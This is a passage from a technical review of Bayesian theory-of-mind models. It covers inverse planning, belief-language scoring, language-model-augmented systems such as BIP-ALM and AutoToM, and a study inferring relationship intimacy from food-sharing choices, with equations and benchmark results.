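The same method can evaluate a sentence about someone's beliefs. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) showed people animations of a player in a maze where boxes might contain keys, and asked them to rate sentences such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1." Participants used the animation as evidence for judging each sentence.

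A language model translates a sentence into logic, and the program adds up the posterior probabilities of all the hypotheses in which the sentence is true. If the player needs a blue key and walks past box 1, for example, hypotheses with a blue key in box 1 become much less probable. The method assumes that the player knows what is in every box, so only the observer is uncertain.

The raw probability turned out not to be the best predictor of people's ratings. If a key is equally likely to be in any of three boxes, "in box 1 or box 2" begins at 67% and "in box 1" at 33%, before the player has done anything. People seemed to ignore this head start and to raise their ratings only when the player's actions supported the sentence. Ying and colleagues therefore compared the probability of the actions a if the sentence ψ is true with their probability if it is false:

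score = P(a | ψ) / (P(a | ψ) + P(a | not ψ))

Without evidence, every sentence scores 0.5. The change raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.86 to 0.92.

*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) presents LaBToM, a later model that drops the assumption that the player knows everything. It gives the player its own probabilities and treats words as thresholds on them. "The player thinks there might be a key in box 3" counts as true if the player gives a key being there a probability of at least 0.20. The threshold is 0.70 for "likely", 0.75 for "believes" and 0.95 for "must". The model's scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.76, compared with 0.10 for a version in which the player always knew the truth.

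To keep the calculation manageable, LaBToM builds each initial belief from three equal units of probability spread over the possible states, so the player's initial probability for any statement must be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The thresholds for "likely", "believes" and "must" differ, but all are at least 0.70, so each word initially requires a probability of 1. The model can still represent comparisons, such as a key being more likely to be in box 1 than in box 2, but finer distinctions would need more units and many more hypotheses.

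### What makes the calculation expensive

With a fixed list of goals, the number of action costs to compute is the number of goals times the number of observed steps times the number of actions available at each step. For Alice's puzzle, this is 3 × 4 × 4 = 48. Computing each cost may require a search, and the number of states to search can grow exponentially with the number of objects. Even the small key-and-door mazes that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used have around 100,000 states, and a puzzle about attacks on computer servers has about 10³⁰.

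The planner determines how much of this space a program has to explore. For the mazes, SIPS took 3.3 seconds to start and 0.7 seconds for each further step. A comparison method that tried to work out in advance what to do across the maze took 55 minutes to start and 0.12 seconds per step, and still didn't produce a usable answer. NIPE avoids most of that preparation too, because it only evaluates actions from positions that Alice reaches.

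Computation time grows in proportion to the number of goals, which can be very large. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) gives the example of someone stacking lettered blocks to spell a word. With 9 to 11 blocks, there can be between 150 and 800 possible English words. The paper's method uses the agent's actions to suggest likely goals. When the agent puts "n" on top of "g", the observer thinks of words that end in "ng", such as "song", and evaluates only those. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) evaluates every goal in turn, but proposes sampling goals when the set is larger. Both approaches save time but may never consider the true goal.

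The number of belief combinations grows faster. K yes-or-no beliefs have 2ᴷ combinations, so 6 beliefs give 64 and 15 give 32,768. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026), which models people deciding whether to evacuate from a wildfire, reports that exact inference remained efficient across this range because a graphics processor could evaluate the combinations in parallel.

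Beliefs that come in degrees are harder to compute with. Spreading k units of probability over n possible states gives (n + k − 1)! / (k! (n − 1)!) different beliefs. With the three units that LaBToM uses, 4 states give 20 beliefs and 20 states give 1,540. With six units, 20 states would give 177,100. The observer also has to consider every combination of belief, goal and possible true state. LaBToM's smallest scenario had 120 combinations and took 0.1 seconds per action on an ordinary processor, while the largest had more than 5,000 and took 20 seconds per action. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not scale readily to large belief spaces.

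Reusing earlier results prevents some of this growth. The shortest path from a given state to a given goal is the same whatever the agent believes, so SIAM and LaBToM calculate it once and use it for every belief. Rewards add little planning because they affect which goal an agent picks but not the best route to it. Changing the action costs takes more computation, because the best route may change and the planner has to search again.

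These savings don't help when nobody can list the possible goals and beliefs. *MindZero* (2026) identifies that problem and the amount of computation planning requires as the two main obstacles to using inverse planning in realistic settings. It instead trains a language model that also accepts images to propose hypotheses and their posterior probabilities without running a planner or applying Bayes' rule each time.

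## Letting a language model replace the planner

Ordinary stories rarely include the options and costs that a planner needs. Several systems therefore keep Bayes' rule but take the action likelihood from a language model. The program describes the situation and a possible goal in words, and the language model estimates how likely a person with that goal would be to act as described. Nobody has to draw a map or assign a cost to each action.

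These systems differ in how much of the work they give to the language model. *Language Models as Informative Goal Priors in a Bayesian Theory of Mind* uses it to propose goals and estimate their prior probabilities, and leaves the rest to inverse planning. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *MMToM-QA*, take the hypotheses from a multiple-choice question and use the language model to estimate action likelihoods. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, have it generate both the hypotheses and the likelihoods, because hand-built models become impractical when there are many possible goals and actions. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, also let it choose which mental states to consider. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, have it write short programs that might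 describe an agent's behaviour, and each program determines its own action likelihoods.

| System | Who proposes the hypotheses | Who supplies the action likelihood | Who combines them |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPE, for comparison | The puzzle, which has three trophies | A planner and the Boltzmann-rational rule | Bayes' rule |
| *Language Models as Informative Goal Priors in a Bayesian Theory of Mind* | A language model, with prior probabilities | An inverse-planning model | Bayes' rule |
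| BIP-ALM, by Jin and colleagues | The answers offered in the question | A language model trained on simulated behaviour | Bayes' rule |
| The hybrid of Gelpí and colleagues | A language model | Likelihood functions generated by a language model | Bayes' rule |
| AutoToM, by Zhang and colleagues | A language model, guided by the question | A language model | Bayes' rule, in a model that the system can revise |
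| ROTE, by Jha and colleagues | A language model, which writes them as programs | The programs, with a fixed allowance for error | Bayes' rule |

### Following a search through a kitchen

MMToM-QA is a benchmark of 600 questions about people looking for objects in a simulated home. Each question comes with a video, a written account and two possible answers, and a system can attempt it with the text alone. In one question, the living-room cabinet contains a bottle of wine and the fridge contains two apples. James opens the fridge, closes it and walks towards the cabinet. He probably wants the wine, since he saw the apples and left them.

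BIP-ALM (Bayesian Inverse Planning Accelerated by Language Models) uses GPT-4 to translate the text into symbols, such as In(apple, fridge) for a fact and "walk towards kitchen" for an action. A program then tracks what James has seen and uses this to work out where he could still expect to find each object. It assumes that he starts out not knowing where anything is.

A second, smaller language model supplies the action likelihood. At each step it receives the state of the home, a possible goal and James's estimated belief. Language models work by assigning probabilities to the possible continuations of a text, so the program can read off the probability of the action James took. If two goals are equally likely at the start, their relative probability afterwards is:

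P(g₁ | actions) / P(g₂ | actions) = ∏ₜ [ P(aₜ | g₁, bₜ) / P(aₜ | g₂, bₜ) ]

Here bₜ is James's belief at step t. Suppose the language model gives closing the fridge empty-handed a probability of 0.6 if he wants wine and 0.05 if he wants an apple. That step alone favours wine by 12 to 1. For questions that involve a particular belief, another factor measures how well the belief fits what he has seen.

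Jin and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models, GPT-J with 6 billion parameters and LLaMA 2 with 7 billion, on 1,000 simulated searches in which the person's goals and beliefs were known. This training replaces the planning that an ordinary inverse-planning system would repeat for every question. The models' action likelihoods therefore reflect both how the simulated people search and what the models had already learned from ordinary text.

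People who had only the text answered 82.5% of the questions correctly, and people who also had the film answered 93.0% correctly. With only the text, BIP-ALM scored 71.7% using GPT-J and 70.5% using LLaMA 2. GPT-4 scored 48.0% when answering directly, slightly worse than guessing. A prompting method that removes irrelevant text raised GPT-4's score to 63.0%.

With either small model, BIP-ALM answered about 82% of the belief questions correctly, but only 62% of the goal questions with GPT-J and 59% with LLaMA 2. It did especially badly on goals when someone opened a container and closed it again without taking anything. This case should be easy for a planner, because a person who wanted something inside would have taken it. BIP-ALM was right 31% of the time with GPT-J and 51% with LLaMA 2, and GPT-4 alone was right less than 3% of the time. The text accounts for some of the difficulty, since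 people scored only 65%, and BIP-ALM also improved when it had the film. But Jin and colleagues acknowledge that its action likelihoods are sometimes wrong because language models make mistakes in planning.

The training and test behaviour came from the same kind of simulation, which could have made the test too easy. Jin and colleagues therefore had three people control the character in two new apartments, then wrote 120 questions about the character's actions. They report that BIP-ALM generalised to this behaviour.

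*MuMA-ToM* (2024) presents a later system, LIMP (Language model-based Inverse Multi-agent Planning), which keeps everything in ordinary language and prompts a language model for the probabilities, without symbols or extra training. LIMP also handles interactions between people, including what one person believes about another's goal. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) keeps the extra training but uses the small trained model to guide much larger ones, with up to 405 billion parameters. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points out that researchers have tested BIP-ALM and LIMP only on multiple-choice questions. In those tests, the systems never had to work out which goals to consider.

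### How AutoToM chooses what to model

BIP-ALM always uses the same structure, in which a person's goal and belief lead to an action. AutoToM selects a structure for each story. In the first version of the paper, from February 2025, it used GPT-4o for all the language work and went through the following steps:

1. It extracts the question, the facts of the situation, and what the character does or says at each point in time.
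2. It chooses a small set of variables that seem sufficient to answer the question. They can include the state of the world and the character's observations, beliefs, goals and actions.
3. Starting with the last time step only, it proposes a few possible values for each hidden variable and discards those that fit the known facts badly.
4. It estimates each local probability, meaning the probability of one variable given the variables that directly affect it.
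5. It combines these into a posterior for the possible answers.
6. If the result is too uncertain, it adds the variable that improves the model most. If no addition helps enough, it brings in the previous time step and tries again.

For a question about a character's belief b, given the state of the world s and an action a, the fifth step can be written as follows, leaving out earlier beliefs:

P(b | s, a) ∝ Σₒ Σ_g P(o | s) × P(b | o) × P(g) × P(a | b, g)

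The sums run over every observation o the character might have made and every goal g the language model proposed. P(a | b, g) is the action likelihood. In LIRAS it would come from a planner, but here the language model estimates it, along with how likely the character was to notice something and what they would then believe.

One of the stories is about Kavya, a florist who sees that her roses are fresh. A monkey then damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging a bouquet with them. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh or damaged. AutoToM first used a model with a state, an observation and a belief, which gave each answer a probability of 0.50. It then added her goal (making a beautiful bouquet) and her action (using these roses), which raised the probability that she believed they were fresh to 0.97.

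To decide whether a model is good enough, AutoToM calculates its utility:

U = −H − 0.02 × n

H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty that equals 0.693 when two answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The number of hidden variables is n, so the second term lowers a model's utility for each variable it includes. Kavya's first model had two hidden variables and a utility of −0.693 − 0.04 = −0.733, just below the threshold of −0.693. Her second model had three hidden variables and a utility of −0.135 − 0.06 = −0.195, so AutoToM accepted it.

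With two possible answers and two hidden variables, one answer needs a probability of only about 64% to meet this threshold. More importantly, the utility rewards certainty and has no term for accuracy. If a story is ambiguous, the best answer may be close to 50–50, but AutoToM will then try to change the model, favouring whichever change makes the answer most certain. This does little harm on a benchmark where every question has a clearly better answer, but it could make the system overconfident about stories that would leave careful readers unsure.

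Kavya's story also shows that the search can compensate for a reading mistake. The text says that she did not know about the monkey, which is enough to answer the question without considering her actions. The first model missed this, but AutoToM still reached the right answer in another way.

### Accuracy and cost

Zhang and colleagues tested AutoToM on five benchmarks, including MMToM-QA. For the two that use films, they converted the visual information into text and gave every system the same text. They also tested a version in which people chose the variables and time steps in advance. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

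| Benchmark | What it asks about | GPT-4o alone | AutoToM | AutoToM with a model chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | Where people think an object is | 77.0 | 88.3 | 88.8 |
| BigToM | A character's beliefs and actions in an everyday story | 82.4 | 86.9 | 86.8 |
| MMToM-QA | Goals and beliefs during a household search | 44.0 | 75.5 | 79.8 |
| MuMA-ToM | Goals and beliefs of people who interact | 63.6 | 81.4 | 84.0 |
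| Hi-ToM | Beliefs about other people's beliefs | 50.0 | 72.5 | 74.0 |
| Average | | 63.4 | 80.9 | 82.7 |

Since AutoToM also used GPT-4o, the improvement comes from how it broke the questions down and not from a better language model. Choosing the variables automatically lowered its score by less than 2 percentage points on average compared with having people choose them.

The gain was smallest on BigToM, whose stories are the most open-ended of the five. Gemini 2.0 Pro, answering directly, scored 86.3%, about the same as AutoToM. Almost all of AutoToM's improvement over GPT-4o was on BigToM's backward questions, which require inferring the belief behind an action, as inverse planning is meant to do. AutoToM scored 76% on these and GPT-4o scored 63%. On the forward questions, which require predicting what a character will believe or do from what they have perceived, both scored about 92%.

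Only two of the benchmarks have questions directly about goals. On those in MMToM-QA, AutoToM was right 62% of the time and GPT-4o 32%. GPT-4o did much worse than guessing, so it must have been biased toward the wrong answer. AutoToM corrected most of that bias but was still unreliable. On the goal questions in MuMA-ToM, AutoToM scored 77% and GPT-4o 57%.

AutoToM used about 11,300 tokens (words or parts of words) and 30 requests to the language model per question. Most of the requests are for local probabilities, so token use rises with the number of variables and time steps. Including every time step in the MMToM-QA stories raised token use from 14,400 to 57,200 per question and improved accuracy by only one point. Across all five benchmarks, using every time step reduced accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to distracting information. Using only the last step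 reduced it to 68.7%.

The systems that answered directly in these tests date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones might need less help. In the version published at NeurIPS later in 2025, Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM also outperforms large reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They add that it can produce confidence estimates similar to people's.

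### Likelihoods without costs

A planner calculates all its action likelihoods from one set of costs. If a door on Alice's obstacle course were locked, every route through it would have a higher cost, and all the affected probabilities would change together. A language model estimates each likelihood from a separate prompt, so there may be no set of costs for which a Boltzmann-rational agent's behavior would match all the estimates. Language models' predictions of what people will do are also often inconsistent with their direct answers about what those people believe or want. Applying Bayes' rule outside the language model makes the final step consistent but can't correct the estimates.

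The rationality assumption is also harder to see. AutoToM has no β, but its prompt for estimating action likelihoods includes the rule that "any action that does not align with the belief is very unlikely", with an exception for characters who want to hinder someone. This rule works like a high β, but to test how much a conclusion depends on it, someone would have to reword the prompt and run everything again instead of just changing a number. The assumption is even less visible in BIP-ALM, because it comes from the simulated behaviour used in training.

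One of AutoToM's own examples shows how it can be overconfident. Mark has searched the stove and four kitchen cabinets for a salmon and is about to open the microwave. Asked whether he thinks the salmon is in there, AutoToM gives "yes" a probability of 0.998. Zhang and colleagues reason that he would not open the microwave unless he believed the salmon was in it. But opening a microwave takes almost no effort, so someone who thought the salmon was probably in the fridge might still check the microwave first if it was closer. A planner that explicitly models effort and degrees of belief would take this into account and would probably be less certain. "Yes" is still the better of the two answers, so the overconfidence does not affect the benchmark score.

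Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the language model's estimates can be inaccurate when several hypotheses about the same variable are similar. This seriously limits goal inference, because the hardest cases involve goals that would lead to nearly the same behaviour. In the version of Alice's puzzle without a pick-up action, for example, a modest error in the probability of her fourth step could have reversed the conclusion.

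Errors can also accumulate over time. Suppose a language model overestimates by 10% how well each action fits one goal relative to another. After 36 actions, the average number in the MMToM-QA films, its estimate of the first goal's probability relative to the second's would be about 31 times too high. Random errors would have a smaller effect because they partly cancel out. AutoToM limits this problem by using as few time steps as possible, but it may miss evidence from earlier in the story.

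A language model can also propose the same hypothesis twice in different words. If it lists "wants a drink", "is thirsty" and "wants a cake", and the program gives each the same prior, drinking starts with twice the probability of cake. AutoToM discards hypotheses that fit the facts badly, but that would not remove a duplicate of a good one. Zhang and colleagues also report that AutoToM sometimes proposes hypotheses unrelated to the question or misses a relevant variable.

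Perhaps the most important difference from a planner is that a language model can score an action without weighing it against the actions the person did not take. The Boltzmann-rational rule divides a total probability of 1 among all the available actions. AutoToM's prompt instead presents one action and offers two answers, "likely" and "unlikely", and the system presumably uses the probability of "likely" as the action likelihood. The prompt also includes the instruction "If it's not certain but it's possible, it's likely." Several incompatible actions can therefore all receive high scores.

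A man leaves a station by the north exit, one of four. Only that exit makes sense if he is going to the park, but any exit will do if he is going for a stroll. A model that divides probability among the exits gives the north exit a likelihood of 1 for the park and 0.25 for the stroll, so his choice multiplies the odds of the park over the stroll by four. But leaving by the north exit is plausible with either goal, and if the language model rates it "likely" both times, the choice of exit has no effect on the posterior. This way of scoring favours vague goals, which are compatible with almost any action.

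A likelihood function like those Gelpí and colleagues propose could in principle avoid this, if it covered all the available actions and its values summed to 1. Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, take a different approach for a robot that builds a structure with a human. The robot and the human each have a private picture of how the structure should look from their side. For each picture the human might have, a language model predicts what the human would do. In a second request, the model compares these predictions with what the human did, and the result serves as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. Generating the predictions first takes some of the alternative actions into account, although the comparison is still a language model's judgment and not a calculation.

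Mangalindan and colleagues defend this as a practical substitute for a Boltzmann-rational model of the human, which might require solving a separate planning problem for every possible picture and could take too long during a conversation. They use ordinary code to check that each of the robot's own moves is physically possible, since a language model's mistakes there would be more serious. In a pilot study with five graduate students, the robot finished in fewer steps with goal inference than without it. This suggests that approximate likelihoods can be useful, but the study was very small and measured teamwork, not whether the inferred goals were correct.

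ROTE (Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables), Jha and colleagues' system, uses programs instead of goals in order to have consistent likelihoods. Its language model writes Python programs that might describe an agent's routine, such as taking toys to the chairs in the living room. Each program predicts one action at every step. That action has a probability of 1 − ε, where ε is a small allowance for error, and the other actions share ε equally, so the probabilities always add up to 1. With five actions and ε at 0.1, the predicted action has a probability of 0.9 and each of the others 0.025. Shorter programs have a higher prior.

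The simplicity has drawbacks for inferring what someone wants. The model treats all unexpected actions as equally improbable, so it doesn't distinguish a slightly longer route from a walk in the wrong direction. A program can also describe a routine accurately without explaining its purpose. Jha and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because people often follow familiar scripts and an observer does not need to know why someone waits at a crossing to predict that they will walk when the light turns green. They criticise systems like AutoToM for generating thousands of tokens per prediction, and report that ROTE predicted actions up to 50% more accurately than the methods they compared it with, including AutoToM. However, they ran AutoToM with language models of 8 to 16 billion parameters instead of GPT-4o, and they tested how well each system predicted the agent's next actions, not how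 well it inferred the reasons for them.

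## Everyday stories and the options nobody took

A system that checks only whether an action is plausible can miss the information in the alternatives, as with the man who could have left the station by any of four exits. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) use a language model to list what the people in a story could have done instead, and a fixed equation to compare those options with what they did.

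In their running example, two people at a food truck share one burrito, taking turns biting from it. A standard inverse-planning model would infer that both wanted some burrito. Most readers would also infer that the two are a couple or close friends, and probably not colleagues, who would find it uncomfortable to share saliva. But if the two could afford only one burrito and had no way to divide it, sharing may have been the only way for both to eat, and readers could infer much less about their relationship.

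### Why a choice needs alternatives

In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (2017), Jern, Lucas and Kemp give the example of a woman who orders a boxed lunch with an aubergine sandwich. If no other box has aubergine, she probably likes it. If hers is also the only box with a cookie, she may have put up with the aubergine to get the cookie.

In one experiment, 85 students were given a set of 47 cards, each showing all the options someone had and the one that person took. Half of the students saw choices about candies and ordered the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked one candy, X. The rest saw choices about electric shocks and ordered the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person could tolerate shock X. For candies, the strongest evidence was a choice to take X alone and give up a bag of four others. Taking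 X and three other candies instead of a single different one was weak evidence, since nearly anyone would do the same.

A model that inverted a Boltzmann-rational choice rule ranked the candy choices in almost the same order as the students did on average, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Jern and colleagues also tried a model that used only the probability of the choice for someone who liked X best, and its correlation was −0.51. This simpler model treats choosing X over one alternative as better evidence than choosing X over two, because each extra option makes any particular choice less probable. The full model avoids this mistake because it also uses the probability of the choice for people who don't like X best.

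The cards showed every option, but a story mainly reports what people did, so it tends to leave out the options they turned down. The two people at the food truck could cut the burrito in half, leave, ask for a free second one, or do many other things a reader would never think of.

Even when a story lists the options, readers may not limit themselves to them. In *Modeling risky food sharing as rational communication about relationships* (Hung, Thomas and colleagues, 2022), 270 people read stories in which someone chose between two ways of sharing a food, such as dividing a pudding into bowls or eating it with the same spoon. They then judged how close the other person would think the relationship was. When someone chose a way of sharing with a moderate risk of exchanging saliva, readers inferred a closer relationship if the rejected option was safer than if it was riskier.

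But a model that compared only the two stated options explained 51% of the variation in the judgments. Adding a third way of sharing, which the story did not offer, raised this to 80%. Hung and colleagues suggest that participants had the full range of options in mind after reading several stories. These analyses departed from the preregistered plan, so they are exploratory, but they suggest that a modeller cannot rely on the text alone to list the options readers compare.

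### Using a language model to list the options

Researchers who study how people interpret language face a similar problem. An unusual phrase can suggest an unusual situation because the speaker avoided the usual phrase, but a model can infer this only if it has the usual phrase to compare against. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression alternatives*, Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) use language models to propose alternatives and, separately, to evaluate them, while ordinary code carries out the remaining steps. In their three case studies, the language models were good at proposing alternatives but evaluated them less reliably, especially when a question called for a theoretical or formal measure rather than an intuitive judgment.

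Chen and colleagues adopt a similar division and use the language model Llama-3.3-70B for both roles:

1. **Proposing actions.** Llama reads the story, the action the two people took, and the question that human participants have to answer. It also receives whatever the participants know about the relationship, the surroundings and how much the two people want the food. Its instructions are to respond like "a regular adult from the United States" and list what the two people were realistically choosing between. It usually gives two to four alternatives, which form the comparison set together with the observed action.
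2. **Scoring them.** In separate requests, Llama rates each action from 0 to 6 for goal satisfaction, effort and interpersonal risk. It rates all the actions for a story in one shuffled list that doesn't indicate which of them the two people took.
3. **Turning descriptions into numbers.** If the story mentions that the two people are very hungry, or that their relationship is somewhat formal, Llama converts this to a number from 0 to 100.

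The program rescales all these ratings to a scale of 0 to 1. It repeats the first step 20 times for every version of every story because Llama's lists vary.

To keep the three scores separate, the instructions require Llama to leave social awkwardness out of its effort ratings and to rate risk without considering who the two people are. If the risk score already depended on the relationship, the equation would count the relationship twice.

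The action likelihoods all come from one equation and add up to 1 within a comparison set. Llama does not estimate any of them, whereas the language model in AutoToM does. The comparison set depends on the observed action. If the two people had walked away from the food truck, Llama might have listed different alternatives. Chen and colleagues therefore present the set as what an observer considers after seeing the action, not as a full list of what the two people could have done beforehand.

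### Adding discomfort to the costs

In the earlier models, an action's cost is the physical effort it takes. Chen and colleagues add the discomfort of doing something too intimate for the relationship. The utility of an action a is:

U(a) = w₁ · d · g(a) − w₂ · effort(a) − w₃ · risk(a) · (1 − I)ᵞ

The first term is the reward. It multiplies d, how much the two people want the outcome, by g(a), how fully the action achieves it. The second term is the total effort for both people, which depends on the surroundings, for example on whether a knife is nearby.

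The last term is the discomfort, where risk(a) measures how much the action exposes one person to the other through saliva, touch, physical closeness or private information. I is the intimacy of the relationship, from 0 for the most formal to 1 for the most intimate. At I = 1 there is no discomfort, whatever the risk. The exponent γ determines how discomfort declines as intimacy increases. When γ is 1, discomfort falls linearly, and when γ is higher, most of the drop comes while I is still low. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set the relative importance of the three terms.

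The equation treats the two people as a single planner with one desire and one view of their relationship. The action likelihood then follows from the Boltzmann-rational rule with β fixed at 1, since the weights already determine how much differences in utility matter. An observer who wants to infer some unknown z, such as the intimacy of the relationship, calculates:

P(z | a) ∝ P(a | z)^α × P(z)

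When α is 1, this is Bayes' rule. An observer with a higher α draws stronger conclusions from the same action. The prior P(z) is the same for every z, so the model's predictions depend only on the evidence from the action.

### The burrito with and without a knife

Suppose, for illustration, that the burrito is worth 3.6 to the two people, fetching a knife to cut it subtracts 1, and leaving is worth 0. Biting from the same burrito causes a discomfort of 2 if the relationship is completely formal and 0 if it is completely intimate. The observer considers only these two kinds of relationship, initially thinks they are equally likely, and has an α of 1.

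| | Utility if formal | Exponential | Utility if intimate | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bite from the same burrito | 3.6 − 2 = 1.6 | 4.95 | 3.6 | 36.60 |
| Fetch a knife and cut it | 3.6 − 1 = 2.6 | 13.46 | 3.6 − 1 = 2.6 | 13.46 |
| Leave | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 19.42 | | 51.06 |

The probability of biting is 4.95 / 19.42 = 0.255 if the relationship is formal and 36.60 / 51.06 = 0.717 if it is intimate. The posterior probability of an intimate relationship is therefore 0.717 / (0.717 + 0.255), or 74%.

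If there is no knife, the totals fall to 5.95 and 37.60. Biting now has a probability of 0.832 in a formal relationship and 0.973 in an intimate one, so the posterior probability of an intimate relationship is 0.973 / (0.973 + 0.832), or 54%. The two people did the same thing, but the observer learns almost nothing about their relationship, because even colleagues would usually share the burrito if the only other option was to go without.

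Changing the reward and the cost of the knife gives these probabilities of an intimate relationship after the two people bite from the same burrito:

| | Knife costs 1 | Knife costs 3 | No knife |
|---|---|---|---|
| They want the burrito a lot (reward 3.6) | 74% | 59% | 54% |
| They want it only a little (reward 1) | 79% | 74% | 73% |

When they only want the burrito a little, leaving is a realistic alternative to biting it. Colleagues would probably have left, so biting is good evidence of intimacy whether or not a knife was available. When they want the burrito a lot, the main alternative is using a knife, and the conclusion depends heavily on how easy the knife was to get.

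An action with no risk can also be informative. Leaving has the same utility in either relationship, but it lowers the probability that the relationship is intimate from 50% to 28%, because biting would have been a more attractive option for an intimate pair.

Paraphrases in Llama's list can also affect the result. If the list contained both "get a knife" and "cut the burrito in half", the choice rule would count them as two options and the posterior would rise from 74% to 79%. Chen and colleagues remove duplicates, but they describe matching by wording rather than meaning, so a paraphrase could remain.

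### Six experiments with short stories

Chen and colleagues tested the model in six preregistered experiments with 1,554 participants. They wrote 16 stories about food and 16 about other things. One is very similar to the burrito story, which they did not use. In it, Carissa and Josh are at a basketball game and have only enough cash for one hot dog. Depending on the version, plastic knives are right next to the stand or the nearest knives are in a restaurant on the far side of the arena, and the two leave without a hot dog, cut one in half, or take turns biting from it.

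The other 16 stories have the same structure. Six involve contact with another person's body or with something that has touched it, such as a lip ointment or a damp towel. Five are about being physically unguarded together, such as sharing a bed or a sauna, and five are about privacy. In one of the privacy stories, two people in the same line of work want to know how their salaries compare. They can avoid the subject, state the exact figures, or describe where their pay stands in a well-known salary survey. Using the survey corresponds to using the knife, since it lets them get what they want with less exposure but more effort.

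Each experiment gave participants some of the causes of an action and asked them to infer the rest:

| Experiment | Stories | Participants | What the story specified | What participants inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Food | 481 | Relationship and surroundings | Desire |
| 1b | Food | 237 | Relationship | Desire and surroundings |
| 2a | Food | 239 | Desire and surroundings | Relationship |
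| 2b | Food | 120 | Desire | Relationship and surroundings |
| 3a | Other | 239 | Relationship | Desire and surroundings |
| 3b | Other | 238 | Desire | Relationship and surroundings |

Participants gave their ratings before and after they learned what the two people did, and the model had to predict the change. When the story specified the relationship, it used one of four levels, from "maximally formal" to "maximally intimate".

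Participants' answers followed the pattern in the burrito table. They judged the relationship to be more intimate when two characters bit from the same food, but less so when the characters wanted the food badly or a knife was hard to get. The relationship also affected their other inferences. They took sharing as stronger evidence that the characters wanted the food when the relationship was formal, because the characters had more discomfort to overcome.

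When the two people bit from the same food, readers who knew that the relationship was formal were also more likely to conclude that the knives were far away. The illustrative numbers give the same result. If getting the knife is initially considered equally likely to take 1 or 3 units of effort, biting raises the probability that it takes 3 to 71% for a formal pair and only 56% for an intimate one.

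The correlation between the model's predictions and people's average changes in belief was 0.991 for the first two experiments, 0.987 for the next two and 0.988 for the last two. The noise ceilings were 0.997, 0.997 and 0.996.

Chen and colleagues compared the full model with two simpler ones. The first, like earlier inverse-planning models, leaves out discomfort. It correctly predicted that people who eat something probably want it, especially if they had to make an effort, but its predictions hardly changed with the relationship, and it could not infer the relationship. The second keeps only discomfort, so it treats risky actions as a direct sign of intimacy. It correctly predicted whether people would think the relationship was more or less intimate, but not how that judgment depended on desire or effort.

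### How strong the evidence is

Chen and colleagues obtained the high correlations after fitting the model's weights to people's answers. To guard against overfitting, they fitted the weights on 15 stories and predicted answers to the remaining one, leaving out each story in turn. In a stricter test, they fitted the weights on the food stories alone and predicted answers to the others, re-estimating only the settings that describe the observer. The correlation was still 0.977, so the weights don't just capture feelings about saliva on food. But all 32 stories offer the same three kinds of action, so neither test shows how well the model would predict answers to a story with a different structure.

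The fitted numbers are also hard to interpret individually. Across the six experiments, the weight on discomfort ranges from 0.14 to 4.24 and α ranges from 0.84 to 27, but their product stays between 3.6 and 6.1. The data seem to determine how strongly readers respond to a risky action, but not whether readers think the action is very uncomfortable or draw strong conclusions from mild discomfort. Chen and colleagues do not interpret the differences between experiments.

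Averaging also raises the correlations, which compare averages for each condition across all 16 stories. In most of the experiments, each average includes about 320 ratings. The model predicts these averages closely, but people who read the same words often disagree, so individual answers are much harder to predict. Which story and version people read accounts for only 24% to 50% of the variation in their answers, depending on the experiment and the question.

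The preregistered measure of success was not the correlation but the log-likelihood, which measures how probable a model makes each participant's individual answers. Chen and colleagues switched the two, reporting the correlation as the main result and the log-likelihood in the supplement. Under the preregistered version of the model, the full model's advantage in log-likelihood per participant was:

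| Experiment | Advantage over the model without discomfort | Advantage over the model with only discomfort |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | 0.11 | 3.30 |
| 1b | −0.03 | 5.30 |
| 2a | 4.33 | 0.08 |
| 2b | 2.55 | 3.06 |
| 3a | −0.03 | 4.06 |
| 3b | 2.12 | 1.92 |

An advantage of 0.1 means the model makes a participant's full set of answers about 11% more probable. The full model has a large advantage only over models that cannot answer at least one of the questions. Where a simpler model could answer every question (the model without discomfort in 1a, 1b and 3a, and the model with only discomfort in 2a), the full model was slightly better or no better. Chen and colleagues argue that the log-likelihood misses the differences between conditions that matter most for their theory. That is reasonable, since only the full model reproduces how the causes trade off. But adding the relationship helped very little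 in predicting what an individual reader will think two people wanted.

After looking at the model's errors, they also added a step that weights each option in the comparison set in proportion to exp(η · S · v(a)), where S is how surprising the observed action was and v(a) is how relevant the option is to the question. For a question about the knives, v(a) is the difference in the option's effort between the version with knives nearby and the one with knives far away, so cutting the hot dog counts for more than leaving. They set η by fitting the model to people's answers, and at η = 0 all options count equally. The step doesn't apply to questions about desire. It improved the log-likelihood in 1b, 2a and 3a, made no clear difference in 2b and made 3b slightly worse. The idea that readers focus on the most relevant alternatives is plausible, but it needs a test on new data.

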